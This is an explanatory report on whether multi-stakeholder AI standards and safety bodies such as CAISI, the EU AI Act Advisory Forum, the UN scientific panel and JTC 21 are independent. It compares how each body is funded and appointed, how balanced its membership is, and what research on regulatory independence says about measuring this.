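# The independence of multi-stakeholder AI standards and safety bodies when government controls their funding and appointments

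## The bodies and how government is involved in them

Multi-stakeholder AI bodies are organisations whose members come from several interested groups, usually the companies that develop AI, civil society (charities, campaign groups and often academics) and government. Some write technical standards for AI, some test AI models, and others advise governments on safety or how to apply the law. Governments founded many of these bodies, and they fund some and choose the members of others. The government that receives a body's advice or test results therefore often has a say in who produces them and what the public gets to read.

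Founders of such bodies commonly try to keep them impartial by giving each group the same number of seats or by requiring that no group dominate. These rules limit what the groups can do to one another, but they do not necessarily limit a government that controls the budget and the appointments. Some older institutions outside AI have faced this issue for decades.

### Standards, evaluations and safety bodies

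A technical standard is an agreed written description of how to do, make or measure something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls it "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, sorts AI standards by purpose. Some define terms, some describe how a company should run a process such as risk management, and others specify how to measure or test a product or how systems should connect to each other. Companies follow standards by choice, but lawmakers can refer to a standard in a regulation, so criteria written by a committee of engineers can become legally binding.

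An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score the results and compare them with those of other models or people. Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The testers may work for the developer, a private firm or a government.

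A safety body tests AI systems for dangers, assesses the evidence about those dangers or advises on how to reduce them. The best-known kind is the AI safety institute, a state-backed technical office. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one, and the European Union's AI Office did similar work.

A stakeholder seat is a place in a body that a member of an interested group holds. What comes with a seat varies, so two bodies with the same mix of members can give those members quite different powers. On the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, the seats belong to national delegations, and each delegation has an equal vote. In the consortium that works with the US standards institute NIST, only organisations can be members, and a seat is a place in joint research. On the United Nations' AI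 panel, a seat belongs to a named person, who does not speak for an employer or a country.

Governments bring in outsiders for practical reasons, most obviously their expertise. In its call for letters of interest, NIST asks consortium members to contribute knowledge of fields ranging from security flaws to psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities), along with models, data and meeting space.

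Access to models is another reason for government involvement. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal parameters, but an unreleased model stays on the developer's own computers. US government testers get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. In car safety, by contrast, the US road-safety agency crashes cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet.

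Governments also want legitimacy. Companies and the public are more likely to trust a standard if a broad range of people helped write it, though *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* also warns of industry capture, in which a body comes to serve the companies it should judge impartially. Civil society groups add knowledge of the people whom AI systems affect. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that the forum is the only formal body through which the law gives civil society a role in guiding how officials apply the AI Act.

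### Five types of body

The first type is a government office with a consortium of outside members. The American example is the AI testing center at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with much the same duties, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In late September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence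 (CAISSI).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, assessing foreign models and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Since the second of two directors left in 2026, the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to run the center jointly.

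The NIST AI Consortium works with this office. In May 2026, NIST changed the consortium's scope and its name, which had been the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Membership has grown from about 200 to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Organisations apply by sending a letter describing what they can offer. NIST screens them and signs a cooperative research agreement with those it accepts. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. Six task groups do the work, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and one of them writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then gives to private standards developers. The consortium is a research partnership, and its members do not govern CAISI.

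An advisory forum is a looser arrangement in which government picks a large group of outsiders and asks for their opinions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created one to advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Under *Article 67* of the Act, the Commission appoints the members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large firms. It chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants, and by ECNL's count 36 of them represent registered non-profits. Five public and standards organisations, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its cybersecurity agency ENISA, hold permanent seats.

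Forum members serve for two years, which the Commission can extend. They are unpaid, according to ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025). They elect two co-chairs and adopt their own rules of procedure. The forum first met on 19 June 2026 and must meet at least twice a year. A separate panel of 60 independent experts advises on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

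An appointed scientific panel is a smaller group of experts who assess research. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members with three-year terms. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

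The panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Four of them work mainly for large US technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Each year it must produce a summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning the summary should inform governments without telling them what to do. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

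Standards committees draft the technical rules. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up the committee JTC 21 in 2021 to write AI standards. The national bodies send delegations of experts, many of whom work for technology companies, and vote on the drafts. Larger countries' votes count for more. Some European organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses take part without a vote.

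The European Commission is involved in JTC 21's work mostly at the start and end. In 2023 it formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. Once they have published such a standard, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may still show that it complies in some other way.

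A self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a public regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, oversees brokers in the United States. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry on FINRA's board. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, supervises FINRA.

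### Four means of control and a fifth behind them

Governments influence bodies like these mainly through appointments, funding, the agenda and publication. Appointments cover who becomes a member, who leads the body and who can dismiss either. A government can shape the membership without choosing every member, by screening applicants or drawing up the list of candidates.

CAISI depends on federal appropriations, which are sums that a legislature votes, usually for one year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year. The UN panel uses existing UN staff and receives gifts. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder.

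Whoever controls a body's agenda decides which questions it takes up, in what order and in what form. The forum may prepare opinions at the request of the Commission or the Board. NIST reserves the right to change the consortium's activities as government priorities change.

Whoever controls publication decides whether findings come out, when, and in whose words. CAISI, for example, stopped publishing its test reports in 2026. Under their agreement with NIST, the consortium's members must use prescribed wording when they discuss the consortium in public and send NIST any opinion article for clearance.

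| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Who sets the agenda | Who decides on publication | Does its output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the NIST AI Consortium | The US government; consortium members supply their own staff, models and data | The administration chooses CAISI's head; NIST admits consortium members | The Commerce Department and NIST | CAISI and the officials above it; NIST clears members' statements | No |
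| EU AI Act Advisory Forum | The Commission runs it; members are unpaid | The Commission, apart from five permanent members named in the act | The Commission and the AI Board, through requests for opinions | The annual report must be public; Article 67 sets no such rule for opinions | No |
| UN scientific panel | The UN, from existing resources, and voluntary donors | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The General Assembly fixes the task; the panel chooses its extra thematic briefs | The panel; the resolution contains no step for governments to approve the text | No |
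| JTC 21 | Participants' employers and national standards bodies, with some EU grants | National standards bodies choose their delegates | The Commission, for standards under the AI Act; otherwise the national bodies | CEN and CENELEC, after a vote of national bodies; the Commission decides on citation | No, but following a cited standard brings a presumption of compliance |
| FINRA | Member firms, through fees | Member firms elect some governors; the board chooses others, including the public ones | FINRA's board, within securities law and under SEC supervision | FINRA; the SEC must approve most new rules | Yes, its member firms |

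A fifth means is the power to change a body's terms or abolish it. Who holds that power depends on the kind of document that created the body. The forum exists under an EU regulation, so the Commission cannot close it alone; the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law. CAISI has no comparable legal basis, so a Commerce Secretary could rename and reorient it by announcement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST by law.

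The UN panel's founding resolution allows the General Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027, partway through the first members' three-year appointments. CEN and CENELEC can dissolve JTC 21 themselves because it is their committee. FINRA is a private corporation, but its authority over brokers depends on its registration with the SEC, which can suspend or revoke that registration if FINRA breaks the law or fails to enforce its own rules.

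## What independence means and how it is measured

A body is independent to the extent that it decides and acts without outside direction. Assessing a particular body's independence requires specifying who might direct it (a government, the industry whose products it examines, or a single donor) and which part of its work they would affect (decisions, staff, money, the agenda or publication). For example, a government testing office may reach its technical findings without interference while a minister decides which models it tests. A standards committee that takes no orders from any ministry may still rely on technology companies for the engineers who write its drafts.

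Political scientists have mostly studied independence from politicians. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, call an agency politically independent to the degree that it makes day-to-day decisions without being influenced by politicians' threats or inducements and without considering their preferences. Because the definition includes preferences, an agency that guesses what the minister wants and does it is dependent even if nobody gave it an order.

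In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) describe an independent agency as one that forms its own preferences and can act on them. They argue that researchers should separately assess its independence from politicians and from the companies it regulates. They look at how often staff move between the agency and either group, how often the agency meets with each group, and who influences its budget.

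### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection from outside control written into a body's law, charter or contracts. Actual independence is how far the body decides, works and publishes without outside direction. A body can be more or less independent in practice than in law. Argentine law gave the governor of the central bank a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) reports that the average governor lasted about a year between 1950 and 1989. In Commonwealth countries, by contrast, drafters typically give ministers wide powers over an agency but expect them to use those powers only in unforeseen situations, so the agency is freer than its statute suggests.

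According to the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), formal safeguards can support a "culture of independence", but only if an agency's leaders and staff apply them in their daily work.

Independence is also different from neutrality, expertise and isolation. An independent panel can hold strong opinions, and a laboratory inside a ministry can make excellent measurements. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper about the European bodies that write standards for the AI Act, separates "epistemic independence" (freedom from undue influence by vested interests) from "epistemic integrity" (sound reasoning and inclusive expertise). It treats the proper authority of experts in a democracy as a third issue. A body that politicians cannot influence is also harder for voters to hold to account.

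Independence does not require isolation, since, as Gilardi and Maggetti point out, every agency's views develop through its dealings with others. The regulators they found most independent of industry took an active part in European networks of regulators, where they gained information and allies. A testing body does not lose its independence merely by talking to AI companies every week.

### Scoring the rules

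Gilardi's *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005) provides a widely used measure of formal independence. He covered 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries and seven fields, from electricity to food safety, and sent officials questionnaires about the rules in their statutes. He scored each answer from 0 to 1, averaged the scores within each of five dimensions, and then averaged the five results, so each dimension has equal weight.

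| Dimension | What earns 1 | What earns something in between | What earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Term over eight years; appointment by the agency's board; no possibility of dismissal; no other government post; no second term; a legal requirement of independence | Term of six to eight years 0.8, five years 0.6, four years 0.4, shorter or at the appointer's discretion 0.2; appointment by parliament and government together 0.75, parliament 0.5, cabinet 0.25; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.67, no rule on dismissal 0.33; one renewal 0.5 | No fixed term; appointment by one or two ministers; dismissal at will; unlimited renewal |
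| Management board | The same, with appointment by the agency head | The same | The same |
| Relations with government and parliament | A legal statement of independence; no reporting duties; no power outside the courts to overturn decisions | Annual report for information 0.67, for approval 0.33; a specialised body can overturn decisions 0.67, the government can do so under conditions 0.33 | Full accountability to politicians, who can overturn any decision |
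| Money and organisation | Fees from the industry; control over the agency's own budget, structure and staff | A mix of fees and government money 0.5; shared control 0.33 to 0.67 | Government money and government control |
| Regulatory powers | Sole authority | Authority shared with another independent body 0.75, parliament 0.5, government 0.25 | Advice only |

In about a fifth of cases, a ministry did the regulating itself, and Gilardi scored these 0. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83.

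Two hypothetical bodies test AI models and advise government, but neither regulates anyone. One is an office inside a ministry. The minister chooses its head, decides how long that person serves, and sets the office's budget, structure and staffing. The office has no board and does not have to report to parliament.

The other is a board that has its own statute declaring it independent and its own income from a levy on AI developers. Parliament and government jointly appoint the members for six years, may renew them once, and may dismiss them only for reasons unrelated to policy. The members must be independent and may hold no other government post. They choose the board's head, who serves on the same terms. The board controls its own budget, structure and staff, and only a court can overturn its decisions. It reports to government and parliament each year, but only to inform them.

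| Dimension | Office inside a ministry | Statutory board with a levy |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Management board | 0 | 0.79 |
| Relations with government and parliament | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Money and organisation | 0 | 1 |
| Regulatory powers | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Most of the office's score of 0.06 comes from an oddity in Gilardi's index, which gives an agency full marks on one item if it has no duties to parliament. The office has none because it answers only to the minister. The board's score of 0.69 is the same as that of Sweden's medicines regulator. If parliament made the board the sole regulator of AI, its score would rise to 0.89, higher than any real regulator in Gilardi's data, although nobody's control over the board would have changed.

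The levy gets the top score because the index measures only independence from politicians. Anyone worried about the influence of AI companies would score it lower. The index also has no items on the agenda, publication or the groups members come from, so a rule giving developers, civil society and government equal seats would not raise the board's score. Seating government officials would lower its total to 0.66, because Gilardi gives lower scores to boards whose members may hold other government posts.

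Several of these scoring choices are open to dispute. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, argue that such an index should not include powers, since an agency can exercise a few powers freely or many under orders. They also question how researchers score laws that omit a rule. When a statute has no rule on dismissing the head, Cukierman and colleagues give it their top score and Gilardi gives it 0.33. Appointment by parliament may also protect an agency no better than appointment by ministers when those ministers command a parliamentary majority.

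Hanretty and Koop therefore used data to estimate how much each legal rule should count. They surveyed 175 agencies around the world and analysed the answers with item response theory, a method examiners use to find which questions separate strong candidates from weak ones. They treated the agencies as candidates and the legal rules as questions. Four items were unrelated to the rest: how the head is appointed, how board members are appointed, whether the agency has exclusive powers, and what it must report to the legislature. A ban on the head holding other public posts separated agencies well and received more than eleven times the weight of the source of funding.

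This result concerns which legal rules tend to occur together, so appointments and money may still matter a great deal in practice. A single score can therefore hide a weak point, because a statute with excellent rules on tenure may leave the whole budget to a minister.

### Turnover as a sign of actual independence

Actual independence is harder to observe, since pressure on an agency usually leaves no record. Cukierman and colleagues looked for signs of it in central banks in up to 72 countries by measuring the average number of times a year each bank changed its governor. A government that replaces governors often can pick people who will do as it wishes and remove those who do not. Governors who expect to leave before the government does also have little reason to start policies that outlast it. Because most countries go at least four years between elections, the researchers put the danger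 level somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, or an average tenure of four to five years.

Between 1950 and 1989, the turnover rate of central bank governors ranged from 0.03 changes per year in Iceland, which had one change in 29 years, to 0.93 in Argentina. More than half of the developing countries had rates above 0.2, but no industrial country did. The legal length of a governor's term accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in turnover, and the ranking of banks by legal independence was almost unrelated to their ranking by turnover.

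Low turnover doesn't always indicate independence, because a governor may stay for decades by never annoying anyone. The authors suspected this was happening in the countries with the lowest turnover rates, including Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom.

They also checked the measure against inflation, which an independent central bank should keep down. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often, while in industrial countries it was lower where the law gave the central bank more protection. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), a later test on a larger set of countries, found that turnover often lost its statistical significance once other influences on inflation were included. It stayed significant only when the sample included countries with very high inflation.

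### Whether the law predicts practice

Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* is the broadest of the studies that test whether formal independence leads to actual independence. They traced 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They measured both turnover and political vulnerability, the share of changes of government after which the agency got a new head within six months. In a typical case, the new Greek government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the 2004 election. Governments rarely dismissed heads openly. More often, heads resigned or were not reappointed, as happened to the chairman of Portugal's competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his pursuit of former state-owned utilities.

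The study combined the two measures into one score for actual independence and ran a regression that allowed for differences between countries. Formal independence predicted actual independence, but the effect was "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, a typical difference between two agencies, raised the score by about 0.2 on a scale whose own standard deviation was 0.82. The rule of law mattered far more. Agencies were also more independent in countries with more veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose consent the government needs to act. The public prominence of the policy area made no difference.

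In their Greek example, the gap between the Greek regulator and its German counterpart was almost 2.25 points. By the regression's estimates, moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would close about half of that gap. Hanretty and Koop still regard statutes as worth improving, because legislators can rewrite a statute but cannot simply vote in a stronger rule of law.

The finding is somewhat fragile. Without the adjustments for rule of law and other factors, the correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, almost zero. When new heads were counted within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant, even at the loosest usual threshold.

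Maggetti (2007), a smaller study that looked more closely at each agency, was more sceptical. It compared 16 Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Germany's finance regulator was freer than its statute implied, while Sweden's had strong legal protection but little independence in practice. Older agencies in the study tended to be more independent of politicians, perhaps because their founders' influence fades. Hanretty and Koop also tested age and found no significant effect, though they caution that data from a single point in time cannot show how an agency changes as it gets older.

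Regulators with more formal independence can have more government allies in their top posts. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined the party ties of about 700 people appointed to the top of more than 100 regulators in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. It measured formal independence using only the rules on agency heads and board members. In the least independent fifth of cases, 14 percent of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35 percent in the most independent fifth. After controlling for the agency's size and age, the country and other factors, the chance that an appointee was a government ally rose from 3 percent at the bottom of the independence scale to between 26 and 28 percent at the top. The odds that an appointee was a government ally were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

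Ennser-Jedenastik argues that ministers who can no longer give an agency orders try to make up for it by choosing someone who thinks as they do. Party ties do not prove obedience, however, and governments with a habit of patronage may write stronger statutes because they are distrusted. He partly answers the second objection by showing that the pattern also holds among agencies within the same country.

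His result is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's, because they measured whether agency heads survive a change of government and he measured who gets the post. A rule against dismissal protects whoever is in office, whether a friend or an opponent of the government. In *Credibility Versus Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik followed the careers of 300 chief executives and found that strong legal protection helped those with ties to opposition parties keep their jobs, whereas in weakly protected agencies such ties shortened their time in office.

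### Small advisory and testing bodies

These results come from established regulators in rich democracies, and there is good reason to expect weaker protection at a small AI body. Governments had a motive to leave economic regulators alone. A company will not invest in a telephone network or power grid if it expects ministers to change the rules afterwards, and an independent regulator makes the government's promise not to do so believable. Gilardi found that regulators of such utilities had about twice as much formal independence as those in food safety, medicines and the environment. Putting pressure on a small office that tests AI models would deter few investors, so a government has less reason to leave it alone.

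The measures also fit such bodies badly. A purely advisory body scores zero on one fifth of Gilardi's index. Turnover means little for a three-year-old organisation, and CAISI has had too few heads for a meaningful average. The EU's advisory forum has two-year terms, so frequent turnover there is by design.

Advisory and testing bodies produce information, so their independence depends heavily on whether they can get the facts and publish them. Public auditing and fiscal forecasting may be better parallels. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* presents scores for national audit offices, which examine government accounts. The index is based on a 2023 survey of 166 offices and covers access to information, legal protection and financial autonomy, among other things. The average score was 73 out of 100, after a third consecutive decline. Financial and administrative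 autonomy had fallen by four points since 2020, many offices had less access to information, and interference by governments was a growing concern. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), written with a development body for public auditors, gives particular weight to trust and relations with stakeholders, neither of which appears in Gilardi's index.

Independent fiscal institutions, the small public bodies that check a government's budget forecasts, are closer still to AI standards and safety bodies in size and purpose. The OECD's *Methodology for the Fiscal Advocacy Index* draws on 22 principles for these institutions, which cover independence, resources, transparency and communication. It also counts how often the media discuss their work. Media coverage is useful to measure for bodies that cannot compel anyone, but a well-known body may still depend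 on the government it advises.

### A hard case: Meta's Oversight Board

The usual definitions concern independence from government, but with Meta's Oversight Board the issue is independence from a company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched the board in 2019 to review its decisions about what users may post, and it also funds the board. Gilardi would give full marks for funding to an agency paid for by fees from the industry it regulates, but here the industry is a single firm that set up the arrangement itself. The board makes sense as a case of independence only if the question is whether it is independent of Meta.

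Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, address the second question, independent in what, in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They write that such a body needs independence in its decisions, finances and membership. The company must be bound by the body's decisions and respond publicly to its recommendations. It must be unable to claw back money or punish members for unwelcome rulings, and the body must control who belongs to it. They propose that AI companies adopt safeguards including irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for stated reasons such as misconduct, and published reasoning. Apart from the public response, most of these measures would protect a body from a ministry equally well.

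Meta's Oversight Board has reportedly issued more than 200 decisions, and its rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down bind Meta. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta can reject. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of them in whole or in part. This adoption rate is weak evidence of independence, because a board could reach it by recommending what the company was already willing to do.

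Yoshino and Lemos apply the same test to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the AI company Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission. The trust has now appointed a majority of Anthropic's board, so it has considerable formal power. But its trustees serve only one-year terms, its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders keep powers to override the trust.

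## How balanced membership works in practice

Rules on tenure, budgets and dismissal protect a body's existing members. Other rules decide who gets a seat and how members settle a question. People tend to call all of these rules "balance", though they do different things.

### Open membership, balance, equal shares and consensus

Open membership means that anyone who meets the stated conditions may join. According to NIST, the NIST AI Consortium is "open to all interested organizations" with knowledge, products, data or AI models to offer. Such a rule controls who may join, but not how many members come from each group. If 200 companies and ten charities apply and all qualify, the companies will outnumber the charities twenty to one.

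The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the US law on outside groups that advise federal agencies, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it has to perform, but sets no numbers. The agency seeking the advice usually decides what counts as balanced, and critics have challenged some of those decisions in court. The act also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence on the advice, whether by special interests or by the appointing authority, the government official or office that chooses the members.

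The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits the bodies that write US standards, usually applies a more exact test. No interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing safety standards, or a majority on a committee writing other standards. A committee that fails this test must try to recruit from the missing groups. A separate ANSI rule bars any category, person or organisation from dominating the process through numbers or superior leverage.

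Whether a committee counts as balanced depends largely on how its interest categories are defined. ANSI's basic categories are producers, users and general interest. A safety committee of 30 could have ten members from AI developers, ten from banks and hospital chains that use AI, and ten academics and campaigners. It would pass the one-third test because no category holds more than a third of the seats, even though companies could hold up to two thirds.

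Equal representation fixes each group's share in advance. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers and gives each chamber a third of the vote, however many members it has. None of the AI bodies described above has such a rule for developers, civil society and government. The joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC gives equal votes to countries rather than to these groups.

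Consensus rules govern how a standards body makes decisions but do not determine who gets a seat. ISO and the IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", and *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts the same definition. The two organisations use consensus to mean general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. A determined minority can therefore hold up a draft, but only if it can afford to keep sending people to meetings.

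A body can have any of these rules without the others, and none of them determines whether the members have any power. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, which defends privately written AI standards as an alternative to traditional regulation, Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out that "multistakeholder" has no agreed definition. They take it to mean, roughly, that at least two classes of actors share authority over a matter of public concern. This definition is stricter than requiring members from several groups, and some of the best-known AI bodies would struggle to meet it.

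### The NIST AI Consortium

The consortium has open membership but little else to ensure balance. NIST's February 2024 list of founding members has more than 200 entries. It includes the big AI developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association that several of them set up. It also includes banks, consultancies, a tractor maker and an arms manufacturer. About one entry in six is a university or part of one. Civil society groups on the list include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI. California's technology department and the federal agency that runs Medicare also joined.

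The members are varied, but they have no obvious way to act together. Each organisation signs its own cooperative research agreement with NIST. The agreement must name everyone who takes part, including informal or short-term helpers, and a new colleague cannot start until NIST returns a signed amendment. NIST's published rules contain no provisions for member votes, elected leadership or balance between groups.

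NIST has chosen the subjects of the six task groups, which include templates for documenting AI models, methods for evaluating them, and chemical and biological security. Members supply the labour and data, and can decide how much to contribute. A company that lends three engineers to a drafting group for a year will probably influence the text more than a charity whose one policy officer joins the calls, although both have signed the same kind of agreement. The private standards developers that receive a "zero draft" revise it and vote on it themselves.

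### The EU's Advisory Forum and Scientific Panel

The AI Act requires the Advisory Forum to be balanced but does not set a share of seats for any group. ECNL, which campaigns for civil society organisations, counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the 174 appointed seats. Legal form is a rough guide to the interests a member represents, since a trade association can also be a non-profit. The Commission also wanted a spread of genders, countries and industries, and specialists in AI literacy and general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The more qualities an appointing authority has to balance, the more freedom it has in choosing, because almost any list of members will be strong on some of them.

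According to FRA (2026), the EU's rights agency, three of the forum's five permanent seats belong to the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The forum's advice covers standardisation, among other subjects, so CEN and CENELEC sit on a body that may comment on the work of their own committee, JTC 21.

Members serve two-year terms, which the European Commission allows to be renewed once, for a maximum of four years. They meet in plenary and in thematic subgroups, and give non-binding opinions on request.

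Even so, a balance rule has no effect until a body has members, and ECNL reports that the Commission took nine months after the call for applications closed to finish choosing the forum's members. During the first half of 2026, there was no forum to consult while officials worked on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI and while the EU was amending the act. In April, ECNL brought together more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers to press the AI Office to set the forum up.

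Unlike the forum, which tries to balance AI developers against other members, the Scientific Panel excludes them because the act requires its experts to be independent of AI providers. Its 60 members also serve two-year terms, and The Brussels Times lists their fields as including frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and the effects of AI on society. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, such as how to evaluate them and which ones pose systemic risks.

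Unlike the forum, the panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can do this without waiting for a request, and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers to investigate. The panel therefore has the stronger formal position, although it is smaller and has no seats for interest groups.

### JTC 21: who may speak and who may vote

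A JTC 21 standard passes through several groups with different rights. Experts write the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. Meanwhile, each country's standards body runs a "mirror committee" of its own members, which agrees on a national position. National delegations take that position to JTC 21's plenary meetings, which settle strategic questions. When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public comment. The national members of CEN and CENELEC then hold the formal, weighted vote.

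Civil society organisations can argue their case in the first of these stages but cannot vote in the last. EU law recognises four European associations as representatives of groups that standards bodies tend to overlook: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for trade unions, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses. They may attend and take part in discussions, and EU grants cover some of their costs. Other non-profits also take part. According to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, including the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, came as part of national delegations. Joining a national delegation is harder, but it lets an organisation help shape a position that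 counts in the vote.

The four associations have some influence even though they cannot vote. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ECOS mostly observes.

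The Commission's officials are also observers without a vote. Seven are registered with JTC 21, and the Commission says they advise on the law and do not draft standards. In February 2025, though, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against the criteria the Commission would use to assess the finished versions, and sent back a list of problems. Their objections carry more weight than those of a trade union with the same formal rights, because the Commission decides whether a finished standard will have legal effect.

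### Counting who takes part

Outsiders cannot easily check whether JTC 21's membership is balanced. Its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended meetings or whom they work for. The committee's online platform lists the national body that nominated each expert but not the expert's employer, so even the Commission says it has no official statistics.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to get round this. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21, added people whom other users had named there, and checked other public material such as conference biographies. It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 belonged to none of these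 groups.

It also looked at the few national mirror committees that publish their membership.

| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Universities and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, people found online | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | One in five | 2 members |
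| Netherlands | 52 | 30 members | Not stated | Fewer organisations than branches of Philips |

The search may have missed over half of the experts, since the Commission put their number at more than 200 and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, put it at more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to expect a bias in who advertises the work on LinkedIn, because a consultant has a commercial motive to mention it and a civil servant or trade union official has much less of one.

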